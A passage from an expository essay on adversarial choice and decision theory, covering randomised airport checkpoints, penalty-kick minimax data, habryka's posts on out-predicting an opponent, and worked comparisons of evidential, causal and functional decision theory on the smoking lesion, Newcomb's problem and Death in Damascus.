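The evidence from the airport itself is much weaker. In January 2009, seven stops at checkpoints turned up firearms, and one car held 16 handguns and several rifles. Taylor and colleagues took this as an encouraging sign that the police were catching potential attackers at a high rate. But they don't report how many cars the police stopped or how many guns the old checkpoints found, and a gun in a car is not usually part of a planned attack. The police had also received a larger budget and were running several checkpoints at once, so even a clear improvement would have been hard to attribute to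 the program. The program's main benefit may be the attacks it deterred, which nobody can count.

### Penalty kicks

Penalty kicks in football are a cleaner test of whether people play such games well. The ball reaches the goal in about 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper must pick a side at about the same time as the kicker, without waiting to see where the ball is going. Most kickers are stronger on one side, and goalkeepers know this.

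*Professionals Play Minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) covers 1,417 penalties from professional matches, mostly in Spain, Italy and England, between 1995 and 2000. The table shows how often the kicker scored. It counts the few shots and dives to the centre as going to the kicker's stronger side, because players said they found the centre and the stronger side equally natural.

| | Goalkeeper covers weaker side | Goalkeeper covers stronger side |
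|---|---|---|
| Kick to weaker side | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| Kick to stronger side | 92.9% | 69.9% |

When the goalkeeper guesses right, kickers are 11.6 percentage points more likely to score if they aimed at their stronger side. But a kicker who always aimed there would face goalkeepers who always dived that way, and would score only 70% of the time. In equilibrium, calculated as for the depot and the shop, goalkeepers cover the weaker side 42.0% of the time and kickers aim there 38.5% of the time. The real figures were 42.3% and 40.0%. A kicker in equilibrium scores just under 80% of the time on either side.

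Palacios-Huerta then looked at the 22 kickers who had taken at least 30 penalties each. Across 808 kicks, they scored 81.1% of the time on their weaker side and 82.7% on their stronger side, a difference that chance could easily produce. The 20 busiest goalkeepers did about equally well on either side, conceding no goal 19.4% of the time when they covered the kicker's weaker side and 20.7% when they covered the stronger one.

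The evidence for individual players is less conclusive. Three of the 42 had success rates on the two sides that differed significantly at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about two. But with around 40 kicks each, a kicker's two rates will often differ by more than 10 points through luck, so these tests could easily miss a player who somewhat favoured the wrong side. The combined figures are more convincing, as is a joint test that found no more variation across the 42 players than chance would produce.

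Shots down the middle may be an exception. Kickers scored on about 87% of them, but a sample of about 106 shots is too small to show that kickers should have aimed there more often.

Besides equal success rates, the theory predicts that each choice will be independent of earlier ones, because an opponent can exploit any pattern. People who try to produce random sequences usually switch too often. According to Palacios-Huerta, an earlier study of professional tennis found that players won equally often with serves to either side but switched sides too often. The footballers' choices showed no such pattern.

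Other studies broadly agree. Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002), in *Testing Mixed-Strategy Equilibria When Players Are Heterogeneous*, had a smaller set of penalties in which most kickers appeared five times or fewer. They couldn't test each player separately, so they tested the theory's predictions for a mixed group, and Palacios-Huerta reports that the data supported those predictions. Sentana (2025), in *Testing mixed strategies in the field*, also found results consistent with the theory in an experiment with junior players who faced the same opponents repeatedly. Laboratory experiments on similar games have often contradicted the theory, perhaps because the subjects had little time to learn an unfamiliar game.

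### An opponent who predicts everything

Kickers and goalkeepers are about equally good at predicting each other. *Diagonalization* (habryka, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, considers an opponent who is far better at it. In the extreme case, the stronger side can predict with little effort everything the weaker side will do, including how it will react to being predicted. The stronger side can then treat the weaker side as part of the environment, test each possible move on its model of the weaker side, and make the move that works best.

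Diagonalization is named after Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, which takes any list of real numbers and constructs one that differs from every number on it. Similarly, the stronger side can look at everything the weaker side has prepared for and do something else. Two sides can't both do this to each other perfectly, because each would have to predict the other's prediction of it, and so on without end.

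Habryka breaks the process into three steps. The opponent gathers information to build a model of its target, uses the model to predict the target's behaviour, and then searches for an action that will reliably produce the behaviour it wants. For example, a thief might watch the guard for a week, work out that the guard investigates every noise, and throw a stone at the shop window to draw the guard away from the depot.

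Each step has a defence. The guard can ignore noises, so that the thief has fewer ways to steer the guard. The company can dismiss the employee who has been telling the thief about the guard's habits. Or the guard can respond to noises unpredictably, so that the thief must watch for much longer to learn anything useful.

*Paranoia*, a post that habryka had published a few days earlier, gives real examples of these defences. Courts keep much relevant evidence from juries in case a lawyer uses it to mislead them. In 1947 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on all civilian federal employees. President Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe that he might do anything to end the war, even use nuclear weapons.

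One commenter objected that the post didn't show that there were exactly three defences. They also argued that the examples had little in common, and that Nixon's plan was simply a threat. The last point seems right, since a threat works by changing what the opponent wants to do, and works best if the opponent can predict that the threatener will carry it out.

habryka replied with the three-step model. It explains where the three defences come from, but habryka concedes that several of the best strategies don't fit it, including independent auditors, networks of trusted people and randomised experiments. The model has only two players, so it has no place for an auditor. It also covers only how to stop an opponent doing harm, not how to do well afterwards.

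Another option, not on the list, is for the company to move the shop's stock into the depot and guard the depot every night. Even a thief who predicted the guard's location perfectly would then get nothing.

Randomising also fails against the extreme opponent that the model starts from. If the thief can foresee even the result of a coin toss, the last column of the table applies, and the company loses more by randomising than by leaving the guard at the depot. Against such an opponent, habryka recommends minimax, which here means assuming that the thief will make the best reply to whatever the guard actually does.

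### What secrecy, randomising and simple rules cost

Secrecy can work very well until the opponent discovers the choice. A company that secretly guards the depot every night loses nothing to a thief who always goes there, but $1 million a night to one who has found out. The company may not know which thief it faces. A bank that hides how it scores applicants makes faking harder, but it also keeps people from learning what they need to improve. ARMOR avoids these problems because its designers assumed that attackers would learn the odds, and the airport benefited if the publicity deterred them.

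Randomising still works if the opponent finds out about it, but the chooser must sometimes do what looks like the wrong thing. The guard is away from the depot one night in four, and on about one night in 16 the thief will find it unguarded and take $3 million. The manager then has to explain why nobody was guarding the more valuable building. The standard theory ignores this problem because it assumes that randomising has no drawbacks in itself. Randomising well is also hard without dice or a computer, because people switch too often when they try to act at random.

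Simple rules give an opponent fewer openings for manipulation. Another commenter on *Paranoia* suggested that this makes firm moral rules most useful in the most hostile environments. But simple rules also shut out true information. *Paranoia* quotes the CIA analyst Samuel Adams, who found evidence in the 1960s that the United States faced about 600,000 enemy fighters in Vietnam. By Adams's account, colleagues refused even a reduced figure of 500,000 because it "wasn't official", and a conference settled on 299,000.

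Ignoring a source altogether can be a mistake, even if an opponent can sometimes exploit it. For example, it was a mistake for the travellers to ignore their scout's reports entirely, because the turret crew only occasionally acted on those reports.

Whether to randomise or follow a simple rule depends largely on how likely the opponent is to see the choice before acting. Suppose the thief always knows the company's odds, and with probability *w* also sees where the guard is. Randomising costs the company an average of 0.75 + 0.75*w* million dollars a night. Guarding the depot every night costs 1 million, so this simple rule is better when *w* is above one third.

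## When the choice is only evidence about the option

A traveller who headed for the fog was likely to meet the gun there. Their choice was evidence about where the gun was, but it did not put the gun there. Decision theorists disagree about how much a chooser should care about such evidence. Someone who ignores it may do foreseeably badly, but acting on it may mean giving up something good to avoid a sign of trouble, without preventing the trouble.

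### EDT, CDT and FDT

Let *K* stand for the facts that the chooser's act can't influence, such as past events and genes, and *C* for the facts that it can. Let *g*(*K*, *C*, *A*) be how much the chooser values the outcome of act *A* when those facts hold. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two older theories so that they differ in only one place. By evidential decision theory (EDT), the value of an act is

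$$V_{\text{EDT}}(A) = \sum_K P(K \mid A) \sum_C P(C \mid K, A)\, g(K, C, A)$$

and by causal decision theory (CDT) it is

$$V_{\text{CDT}}(A) = \sum_K P(K) \sum_C P(C \mid K, A)\, g(K, C, A)$$

An evidentialist asks how likely each fact in *K* is given the act, while a causalist sets the act aside when judging how likely the fact is, because the act can't change it. The two agree whenever the act gives no evidence about *K*, as in most everyday decisions.

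*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes another rule, FDT, which treats a person's way of deciding as a mathematical function. The chooser looks for the output of that function that would lead to the best result. Two working calculators will give the same answer to a sum, although neither affects the other. Similarly, if someone predicts a choice by working through the chooser's reasoning, the prediction and the choice both depend on what that reasoning concludes. The formula looks like the one for CDT, but an accurate prediction no longer belongs in *K*, because it varies with the function's output.

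### The smoking lesion

In the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that smokers got more cancer because a genetic trait caused both the cancer and the desire to smoke. According to the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, the companies assumed that people who believed this would keep smoking. Under the simplest reading of evidential decision theory, those people should have quit anyway.

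In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the chooser and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000.

The answer under EDT also depends on how many people smoke. Suppose half the population has the lesion, and 80% of those people smoke, compared with 20% of everyone else. Then 80% of smokers have the lesion, and 79.4% of smokers get cancer, compared with 20.6% of people who abstain. Under EDT, smoking is therefore worth 0.206 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $207,000, and abstaining is worth $794,000. CDT uses the overall cancer rate of 50% for both options, so smoking is worth $501,000 and abstaining $500,000. FDT gives the same figures as CDT, because the lesion doesn't depend on how anyone decides.

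The lesion has the same role as the fog. If a sealed lottery decided who smoked, half the smokers and half the abstainers would get cancer, so by that test smoking does not affect the chooser's health. Someone who abstains gives up $1,000 worth of pleasure without preventing cancer.

A correlation like this can arise even without a common cause. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern describes Muggsy, who lives on a planet where two genes make people short. One also disposes them to smoke, and the other disposes them to get lung cancer. Suppose each gene occurs independently in a tenth of people and nobody else is short. A short person with the smoking gene has a 10% chance of also having the cancer gene, but a short person without the smoking gene must have the cancer gene. Muggsy knows he is short, so for him *not* smoking is evidence that he has the cancer gene. An evidentialist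 in his place might take up smoking despite disliking it, even though smoking would do nothing to prevent cancer.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known puzzle of this kind in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. The chooser may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in box B if they expected the chooser to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

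An evidentialist values taking only box B at $990,000, because there is a 99% chance that the box holds the million given that choice. Given that the chooser takes both boxes, the chance is 1%, so the evidentialist values that option at $11,000 (0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000). A causalist uses the same probability for both options, because the predictor has already finished. Whatever that probability is, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. FDT gives the same values as EDT here, because if the chooser had reached a different conclusion, the predictor would have made a different prediction.

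The table sets the two puzzles side by side, assuming that the causalist thinks box B is as likely to be full as empty.

| | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion: smoke | $207,000 | $501,000 | $501,000 |
| Lesion: abstain | $794,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Newcomb: take both boxes | $11,000 | $501,000 | $11,000 |
| Newcomb: take only box B | $990,000 | $500,000 | $990,000 |

With these prizes, the predictor only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time for an evidentialist to take one box. Predictions this weak are common, and the problem can also arise between two people who think alike. In an example from *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, two prisoners must each decide whether to confess. If both confess, they get five years each, and if both stay silent, they get one. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets eight years. Confessing is better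 for each prisoner whatever the other does. But if each is 80% sure that the other will make the same choice, their expected sentence is 4 years if they confess and 2.4 if they stay silent, so two evidentialists would stay silent.

In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one, according to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

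People disagree here even about whether choosing an option changes its value. A causalist says that *v*₀ and *v*₁ are equal, because taking the boxes doesn't change what is in them. Someone who accepts FDT says that a person who takes both boxes and finds box B empty has lost a million dollars by being someone who would take both, so *v*₀ − *v*₁ should include that loss.

### The argument for taking both boxes

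The argument from dominance is short:

1. Box B is already full or empty, and nothing the chooser does now will change which.
2. If it is full, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000.
3. If it is empty, taking both pays $1,000 and taking one pays nothing.
4. If one option is better than the other in every possible state of the world, and the choice can't affect which state is actual, then the chooser should take the better option.
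5. So the chooser should take both boxes.

*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* adds a friend who has seen inside box B and wants the chooser to do well. The friend would advise taking both boxes whether B was full or empty. The chooser therefore knows the friend's advice without asking, and it seems odd to ignore advice from a well-meaning person who knows more.

An evidentialist will reject the fourth premise. Everyone agrees that dominance reasoning needs some independence condition. A student might argue that they will either pass the exam or fail it, and that either way they will have more fun if they don't study. This is a bad argument because studying makes passing more likely. An evidentialist thinks the argument for two boxes goes wrong in the same way, because taking one box also makes the million more likely, in the sense that *P*(full | one box) is much higher than *P*(full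 | both). A causalist answers that studying helps cause the pass, whereas taking one box does nothing to cause the million to be there. The argument for two boxes therefore depends on the causal reading of independence, which is what the two sides disagree about.

### The argument for taking one box

The main argument on the other side points to how people actually fare. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, thinks its most persuasive form is an inference to the best explanation:

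1. On average, people who take one box end up much richer than people who take both ($990,000 against $11,000 with the numbers above).
2. The best explanation is that taking one box is rational and taking both is not.
3. So taking one box is rational.

A causalist would not accept the alternative argument that the rational option is the one with the highest average return among people who choose it, because that criterion is evidential decision theory (EDT).

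Wells rejects the second premise. He imagines an observer who fills box B for people with blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. If blue-eyed people also tend to take one box, they will be much richer than the others, although each of them has given up $1,000 for no reason. Causalists say that Newcomb's predictor similarly rewards a disposition that the chooser already has. The philosopher David Lewis wrote in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that the irrational are "pre-rewarded". People who take both boxes could not have got the million, because it wasn't there when they chose.

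But eye colour doesn't depend on what anyone chooses, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an accurate prediction does. In their view, a person only has to take one box predictably to get the million. They also argue that a causalist already treats the predictor and the lesion differently. Before the prediction, a causalist would gladly bind themselves to take one box, because this would cause the predictor to fill it, but they wouldn't bind themselves to give up smoking in the lesion case, because that wouldn't prevent the cancer.

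This shows that it is better to be the sort of person who takes one box, but it doesn't show whether taking one box is rational once the predictor has left. Here FDT has awkward consequences. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* considers a version with two transparent boxes, where a follower of FDT who can see the million will still leave the $1,000 behind. Schwarz points out that CDT does better when we compare people facing the same boxes, and that FDT does better only if we also count its followers' better chance of finding a full box. FDT also requires the chooser to imagine a mathematical function giving an output that it doesn't give. Nobody has worked out in general what else would then be different, and Yudkowsky and Soares leave this as an open problem.

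Lewis, who favoured taking two boxes, concluded that the argument about riches was a standoff. He had hoped both sides could agree that a good enough predictor can reward irrational people, whatever rationality turns out to be. But an evidentialist can consistently hold that nobody can reward irrationality except by surprise. Suppose a predictor announces that the million will go only to people who make the choice that is irrational by EDT. If the chooser believes this, that choice becomes excellent news and therefore rational by EDT, so the policy contradicts itself.

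### The tickle defence

Many evidentialists would rather not recommend abstaining in the lesion case. One way to avoid this is the tickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s. The lesion presumably leads people to smoke by giving them a craving, and people can usually tell whether they have a craving before they decide whether to smoke.

Take 1,600 people, half of them with the lesion. Suppose 700 of the 800 with the lesion have the craving, and so do 100 of the 800 without it. With or without the lesion, 90% of people who have the craving smoke, and so do 10% of people who don't have it. These numbers reproduce the earlier figures, with 80% of smokers and 20% of abstainers having the lesion. But they look different once we separate people by craving:

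| | Number of people | Number with the lesion | Share with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving, smokes | 720 | 630 | 87.5% |
| Craving, abstains | 80 | 70 | 87.5% |
| No craving, smokes | 80 | 10 | 12.5% |
| No craving, abstains | 720 | 90 | 12.5% |

Once someone notices the craving, their chance of having the lesion is 87.5% whether or not they smoke, so an evidentialist who enjoys smoking should smoke. Khan (2023) gives the general reason in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. If the lesion makes no difference to whether people with the same beliefs and desires smoke, then, among those people, smoking is no evidence of having the lesion.

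The defence works in the lesion case as long as the lesion acts only through desires that the chooser can recognise. If the lesion also weakened willpower, giving in to the craving would be further evidence of having the lesion.

Eells thought that the same reasoning would lead an evidentialist to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The predictor presumably forecasts the choice from the chooser's beliefs and desires. Rational choosers know their own beliefs and desires, so the act should give them no further evidence about the money. The argument is much less convincing here, because a predictor with a brain scan might know things about the chooser that introspection can't reveal. Lewis also objected that people who don't know themselves perfectly need a theory of rational choice too.

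Even a chooser with good self-knowledge may have trouble using it. An evidentialist prefers one box as long as taking it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.1 percentage points, since 0.1% of a million dollars is the $1,000 in box A. In a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, this difference in probability shrinks towards zero as choosers become sure of what they will do. They begin by leaning towards one box and grow more confident that they will take it. When they are nearly certain, the difference falls below 0.1 points and taking both boxes looks better, so they lean back towards taking both. Many get stuck at this point, almost decided on one box.

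Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, changes one assumption in this model. The difference now keeps shrinking as long as the chooser keeps thinking, even if they are still undecided. They may lean towards one box at first, but they settle on taking both once the difference is small enough. EDT and CDT then agree. Huttegger accepts that the two theories may still disagree if the chooser believes the predictor knows more about how they decide than they can find out by thinking. That seems a natural belief about a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Khan found that in Death in Damascus the same method makes the two theories agree only under further, questionable assumptions.

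Stern describes a more direct way to get the causalist's answer: treating the choice as an intervention. The lesion ordinarily influences whether people smoke, but a deliberate decision to smoke is a separate cause of smoking that doesn't depend on the lesion. Given such a decision, the chance of cancer is 50% whether the person decides to smoke or not. That independence is plausible for a lesion, but assuming it in Newcomb's problem assumes much of what is in dispute, because the predictor is supposed to have foreseen the decision itself.

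### Paying to avoid bad news

Lewis complained that EDT favours an irrational policy of managing the news. Suppose the chooser in Newcomb's problem may look into box B before deciding. An evidentialist who sees what is in it will take both boxes, as a causalist would, because the choice is no longer evidence about whether the million is there. Knowing this beforehand, the evidentialist expects to find the box empty if they look. With a 99% accurate predictor, they would pay up to $979,000 to choose without looking. But evidentialists who pay a small fee to avoid looking still end up richer than causalists, so paying isn't clearly a mistake.

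Wells therefore devised a case in which everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The chooser must take the box, and can either take it free or pay $3,000 for it, which makes no difference to what is inside. A predictor, whom we can assume is perfect, then sets a light:

- the light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects the chooser to take it free;
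- it is off if the box holds the bill and the predictor expects the chooser to pay;
- in the other two cases, the predictor tosses a coin.

The chooser may look at the light, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking. If the light is on, paying for the box is a sure sign that it holds the cheque, for a gain of $3,000. If they take it free, there is a one-in-three chance that it holds the bill, and the average gain is $2,667. If the light is off, paying goes with an average loss of $3,667, and taking the box free goes with a certain loss of $4,000. So whatever the light shows, an evidentialist who looks will pay $3,000 for a box they could have had free. An evidentialist who foresees this pays $2,000 not to look, takes the box free, and loses $1,000 on average. A causalist looks at the light, takes the box free whatever it shows, and gains $1,000 on average.

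Here the evidentialist ends up poorer and can't attribute the difference to how the coin landed. Isaacs and Levinstein object that Wells's two choosers have different beliefs about what they will do later, so they don't face quite the same problem.

Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Lewis about EDT, but they think Newcomb's problem is a poor way to show what is wrong with it. Philosophers still disagree about the right answer, and people can take one box for reasons unrelated to managing the news, as followers of FDT do. Isaacs and Levinstein's own example has no predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin in private. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. First he goes through two rounds in a cell, and the captors erase his memory after each. In each round a light flashes red or green, with a 90% chance of red if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads.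 Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure that the light will be red in any later round. He is certain that he always makes the same decision when he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

Paying can't change how the coin landed, but an evidentialist who dreads torture enough will pay, because torture is less likely given that John pays. Suppose 200 prisoners are in John's position and 100 of them face torture. If none of them ever pays, those 100 see 180 red flashes in total and the 100 who will go free see 20, so a red flash means a 90% chance of torture. If they all pay whenever they see red, the totals rise to 189 and 29, and a red flash means only an 86.7% chance. The captors still torture 100 prisoners. The payments have only added 18 red flashes, half of them seen by prisoners who will go free, which makes each red flash a slightly weaker sign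 of torture.

Some philosophers would dispute these probabilities because they think John learns from a red flash only that he sees red at least once. On that view, his chance of torture is about 84% whether he pays or not. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this objection by using a second coin toss to determine which flash is bright and which is dim, so that no two flashes look the same. The figures of 90% and 86.7% then follow on all the major views about such cases.

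The tickle defence doesn't help, because John's act is evidence about what he does in the other round, and there is no craving or hidden trait behind the connection for him to notice. The argument from average winnings now counts against EDT as well, since people who pay are poorer and no less likely to face torture. John should keep his dollar according to both CDT and FDT. An evidentialist could avoid paying by adding a rule that a choice must still look best after it is made, but Isaacs and Levinstein doubt such rules because the rules sometimes forbid every option.

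This seems to be the strongest of the three cases against EDT. It requires a chooser with erased memories, although Isaacs and Levinstein note that twins who always choose alike would work instead.

### People who choose because of the correlation

The cancer rates in the lesion case came from people who smoked or abstained according to whether they wanted to smoke. Someone who abstains because of those rates is abstaining for a different reason, so the rates don't apply to them. Suppose 1,000 people, half of them with the lesion, read the statistics and all decide not to smoke. About 500 of them (50%) will get cancer, compared with 20.6% of earlier abstainers. They expected their choice to be worth $794,000, but it is worth $500,000. If everyone reasoned as they did, nobody would smoke, and abstaining would no longer be evidence about who has the lesion.

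Statisticians call the group from which one takes a probability the reference class. An evidentialist needs the rate among people who chose for the same reasons and with the same information, and there is often no record of such people. In medicine, for example, patients who receive a powerful drug may die more often than others because doctors give it to the sickest. A doctor who decides by coin toss who gets the drug should not expect the same death rate among those who get it. Working out which rate is the right one usually takes some knowledge of what caused people to choose as they did, and EDT was supposed to do without causes. This is a problem for the defence that a careful evidentialist would allow for such differences and never use the wrong rate.

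The failure is also a case of Goodhart's law. Abstaining is a good proxy for health as long as people use it only for selection. A life insurer that accepts only non-smokers will get customers with a cancer rate of 20.6%, the same as in the records. Someone who gives up smoking to become healthier changes the proxy without lowering their risk of cancer, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a causal failure. The insurer's method will eventually fail too if the discount for non-smokers is large enough, because smokers with the lesion will quit to get the discount.

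Newcomb's problem avoids this difficulty only if the predictor is also accurate about people who take one box because of the predictor's record. Suppose the predictor has been wrong about ten of the 1,000 people who have chosen so far. If only 20 of them chose with that record in mind, all ten mistakes could be among those 20. The predictor would then have done no better than a coin toss on the people a careful evidentialist most resembles. For that evidentialist, the million would be equally likely whether they took one box or two, so even under EDT they should take both.

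## When every choice is evidence against itself

A causalist can solve Newcomb's problem without knowing whether box B is full, because taking both boxes pays $1,000 more either way. In some other problems, the best act according to CDT depends on what the predictor has probably done, and therefore on what the chooser expects to do. Leaning towards an option can then be a reason to prefer another. Philosophers call this decision instability, and several well-known objections to CDT rely on it.

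### Death in Damascus

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) gave the standard example. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then promises to come for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. The story is older, and *Death in Damascus*, a web page that reprints the passage, mentions a version in a play by Somerset Maugham.

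To turn this into a decision problem, suppose the man knows that Death works from an appointment book written weeks ago, based on very reliable predictions. He dies if the book names the city he is in and survives otherwise. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) assumes that the man values his life at $1,000, that fleeing costs $1, and that Death predicts perfectly.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
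|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999 | −$1 |

Let *p* be the man's probability that he will stay, which is also his probability that Death is in Damascus. According to CDT, staying is then worth 1,000(1 − *p*) dollars and fleeing is worth 1,000*p* − 1 dollars. If he is 90% sure he will stay, staying is worth $100 and fleeing is worth $899, so he should flee. But once he notices that he prefers to flee, he has to become more confident that he will flee, and so more confident that Death is in Aleppo.

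Suppose that each time he recalculates, he shifts his probability by 2.5 percentage points towards the better option for every $100 of difference between them.

| Recalculation | Probability of staying | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90.0% | $100 | $899 |
| 1 | 70.0% | $300 | $699 |
| 2 | 60.0% | $400 | $599 |
| 3 | 55.0% | $450 | $549 |
| 4 | 52.5% | $475 | $524 |

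He is approaching 50.05%, where both options are worth $499.50 and he has no reason to shift further. If he instead shifted by 10 percentage points for every $100, he would swing between 90% and 10% forever, like the traffic app that alternated between sending everyone to the shortcut and sending nobody there.

In this version he dies whatever theory he follows. An evidentialist regards both cities as fatal and stays in Damascus to save the dollar. FDT also has him stay, because if his reasoning had led him to Aleppo, Death would have predicted Aleppo. A causalist might pay the dollar and flee. Just before choosing, a causalist values each city at about $500, but the one he picks is worth nothing. He would call the shortfall selection error, since the city was already fatal, whereas a follower of FDT would call it a loss from being chosen.

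### A ticket that pays on survival

Now suppose the man can buy a $1 ticket that pays $11 if he survives, and must decide about the ticket and the city together. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* describes a causalist who at first thinks they have only a 0.01% chance of going to Aleppo. After Death's warning, they are 99.99% sure that Damascus is the fatal city, so they decide to flee to Aleppo and buy the ticket, which seems to be worth nearly $11. Once they see themselves fleeing, they realise that the ticket is worthless, and the seller can buy it back for one cent, making a profit of 99 cents.

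A causalist who recalculates before choosing still buys the ticket. When they are undecided, each city looks 50% likely to be safe, so the ticket looks worth $5.50.

The ticket is meant to show that CDT evaluates options with probabilities that nobody should bet on. In the notation for interventions, P(survive | do(flee)) is 50%, while P(survive | flee) is zero. The causalist knows the second figure and would refuse the ticket if it were offered on the road to Aleppo. They buy it only when the bet is part of the act, because they evaluate acts by the first figure. *Dutch-Booking CDT* extends the method to other problems where the two probabilities differ. The seller offers one bet along with the choice and another straight afterwards, before the chooser has seen anything new. Followers of EDT and FDT wouldn't buy the ticket, because they calculate that it never pays out.

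### One dangerous option and one safe one

Both options are equally bad in the Damascus case, but Andy Egan's psychopath button case, from 2007, has one clearly safe option. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. He thinks he probably isn't a psychopath, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

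Before Paul makes up his mind, CDT favours pressing the button, because the danger depends on whether he is a psychopath, and pressing won't make him one. EDT favours leaving the button alone, and so do most people. *Egan and Agents*, which defends a modified form of EDT, reports that philosophers who hadn't studied decision theory strongly supported this answer in informal polls. Lewis had compared evidentialists to ostriches because they avoid bad news instead of bad outcomes. But the paper argues that Paul would also be behaving like an ostrich if he ignored the evidence that pressing the button would give him about its effects.

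The murder lesion is a similar case, with numbers that make it easier to see what CDT recommends. Someone has a gun aimed at a despot. Killing him would improve life in the country by 10 units, but shooting and missing would make it worse by 30, because the despot would take revenge. A brain lesion gives some people the nerve to shoot but also makes their hands shake. Out of every 1,000 people, 200 have the lesion, and 160 of them would shoot and miss. Of the 800 without it, 80 would shoot, and they would all hit.

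CDT starts from the 20% chance that the person has the lesion, so shooting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2 units. But 160 of the 240 people who shoot have the lesion. The average result for those who shoot is therefore a loss of 16.7 units, so an evidentialist would not shoot.

FDT's answers depend on how one describes the cases. Soares and Levinstein suggest that being a psychopath is partly a matter of what one would do in different circumstances. On that reading, Paul's reasoning determines both whether he presses and whether he is a psychopath, so he should refrain. A lesion seems different, since nobody gets one by reasoning in a certain way. If the lesion doesn't depend on the person's decision procedure, FDT appears to give the same first answer as CDT, which is to shoot. Soares and Levinstein mention that the murder lesion is supposed to be a counterexample to FDT, but argue that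 FDT gives the right answer when one describes the case correctly.

Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that Egan's cases don't refute CDT unless Newcomb's problem already does. Ahmed is a critic of CDT and later devised a different counterexample, which involves a coin.

### Choosing only what one would still endorse

One response is to choose only *ratifiable* options, which are those that would still look best to a chooser who was sure of taking them. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced this test in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, and Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes it as bringing the idea of equilibrium into individual choice.

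In Newcomb's problem this gives the causalist's answer, which is to take both boxes. People who are sure they will take both expect box B to be empty and are still glad of the $1,000, while people who are sure they will take only box B expect it to be full and would prefer to have the $1,000 as well.

The test is much less helpful in the unstable cases. In Damascus, neither city passes. Pressing the psychopath button fails, as it should, but so does not pressing it, because someone who is sure they won't press it has good evidence that pressing would be safe. In the murder lesion, only 40 of the 760 people who don't shoot have the lesion, so someone sure of not shooting would expect to gain 7.9 units by shooting. The safe option therefore fails along with the dangerous one, although Egan's cases were supposed to show that the safe option is right.

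A defender of ratifiability can add options that involve chance. If the man in Damascus can toss a coin whose outcome Death can't predict, a plan to go where the coin sends him is ratifiable, since the two cities are then equally likely to be safe. This defense works only when such a coin is available.

### Deliberating until beliefs settle

Brian Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce take the recalculations more seriously. On Joyce's account, the man in Damascus should not flee just because fleeing looks better at first. The fact that it looks better is evidence about what he will do, and therefore about where Death is. He loses nothing by using this evidence, so he should keep recalculating until nothing changes, which leaves him at 50.05%.

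Causalists disagree about what he should do then. Lu explains in *On Dicing with Death* that William Harper thought the man should choose between the cities at random, giving each the probability he has reached for it. Joyce lets him pick arbitrarily among the options that still have some probability. According to Soares and Levinstein, Arntzenius thinks that at this point CDT only determines what the man should believe.

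In the murder lesion, someone who begins with a 24% chance of shooting (the share of people who shoot) finds shooting attractive and leans towards it. By the time they are 32% sure they will shoot, their chance of having the lesion has risen from 20% to 25%. Shooting and not shooting then both have an expected value of zero, so deliberation stops. In the psychopath button, Paul would stop when nearly certain not to press, because death is so much worse than living among psychopaths. Soares and Levinstein admit that this comes close to the right answer.

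But it is only close, because Joyce permits either act at the end of deliberation, so Paul may still press. If people facing the despot shot with the 32% probability they had reached, and the statistics applied to them, they would lose 5.4 units on average. If they never shot, they would lose nothing. A causalist could object that the statistics describe people who shot because they had the nerve, and may not apply to people who reasoned their way to a 32% chance of shooting.

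Arbital raises two more problems. At the stopping point every option looks equally good, so a separate rule is needed to explain why the man should randomise in those exact proportions. Once he sees himself riding towards Aleppo, he also has new evidence about where Death is and will want to turn back. Khan found that, on a plausible reading, Huttegger's model of deliberation doesn't lead to a definite choice in such problems either.

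Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, suggests that some of the discomfort comes from ignoring risk, since a cautious causalist has an extra reason not to press the psychopath button. Solomon accepts that caution can't explain every such case, and that how causalists should respond to pure instability is an open problem.

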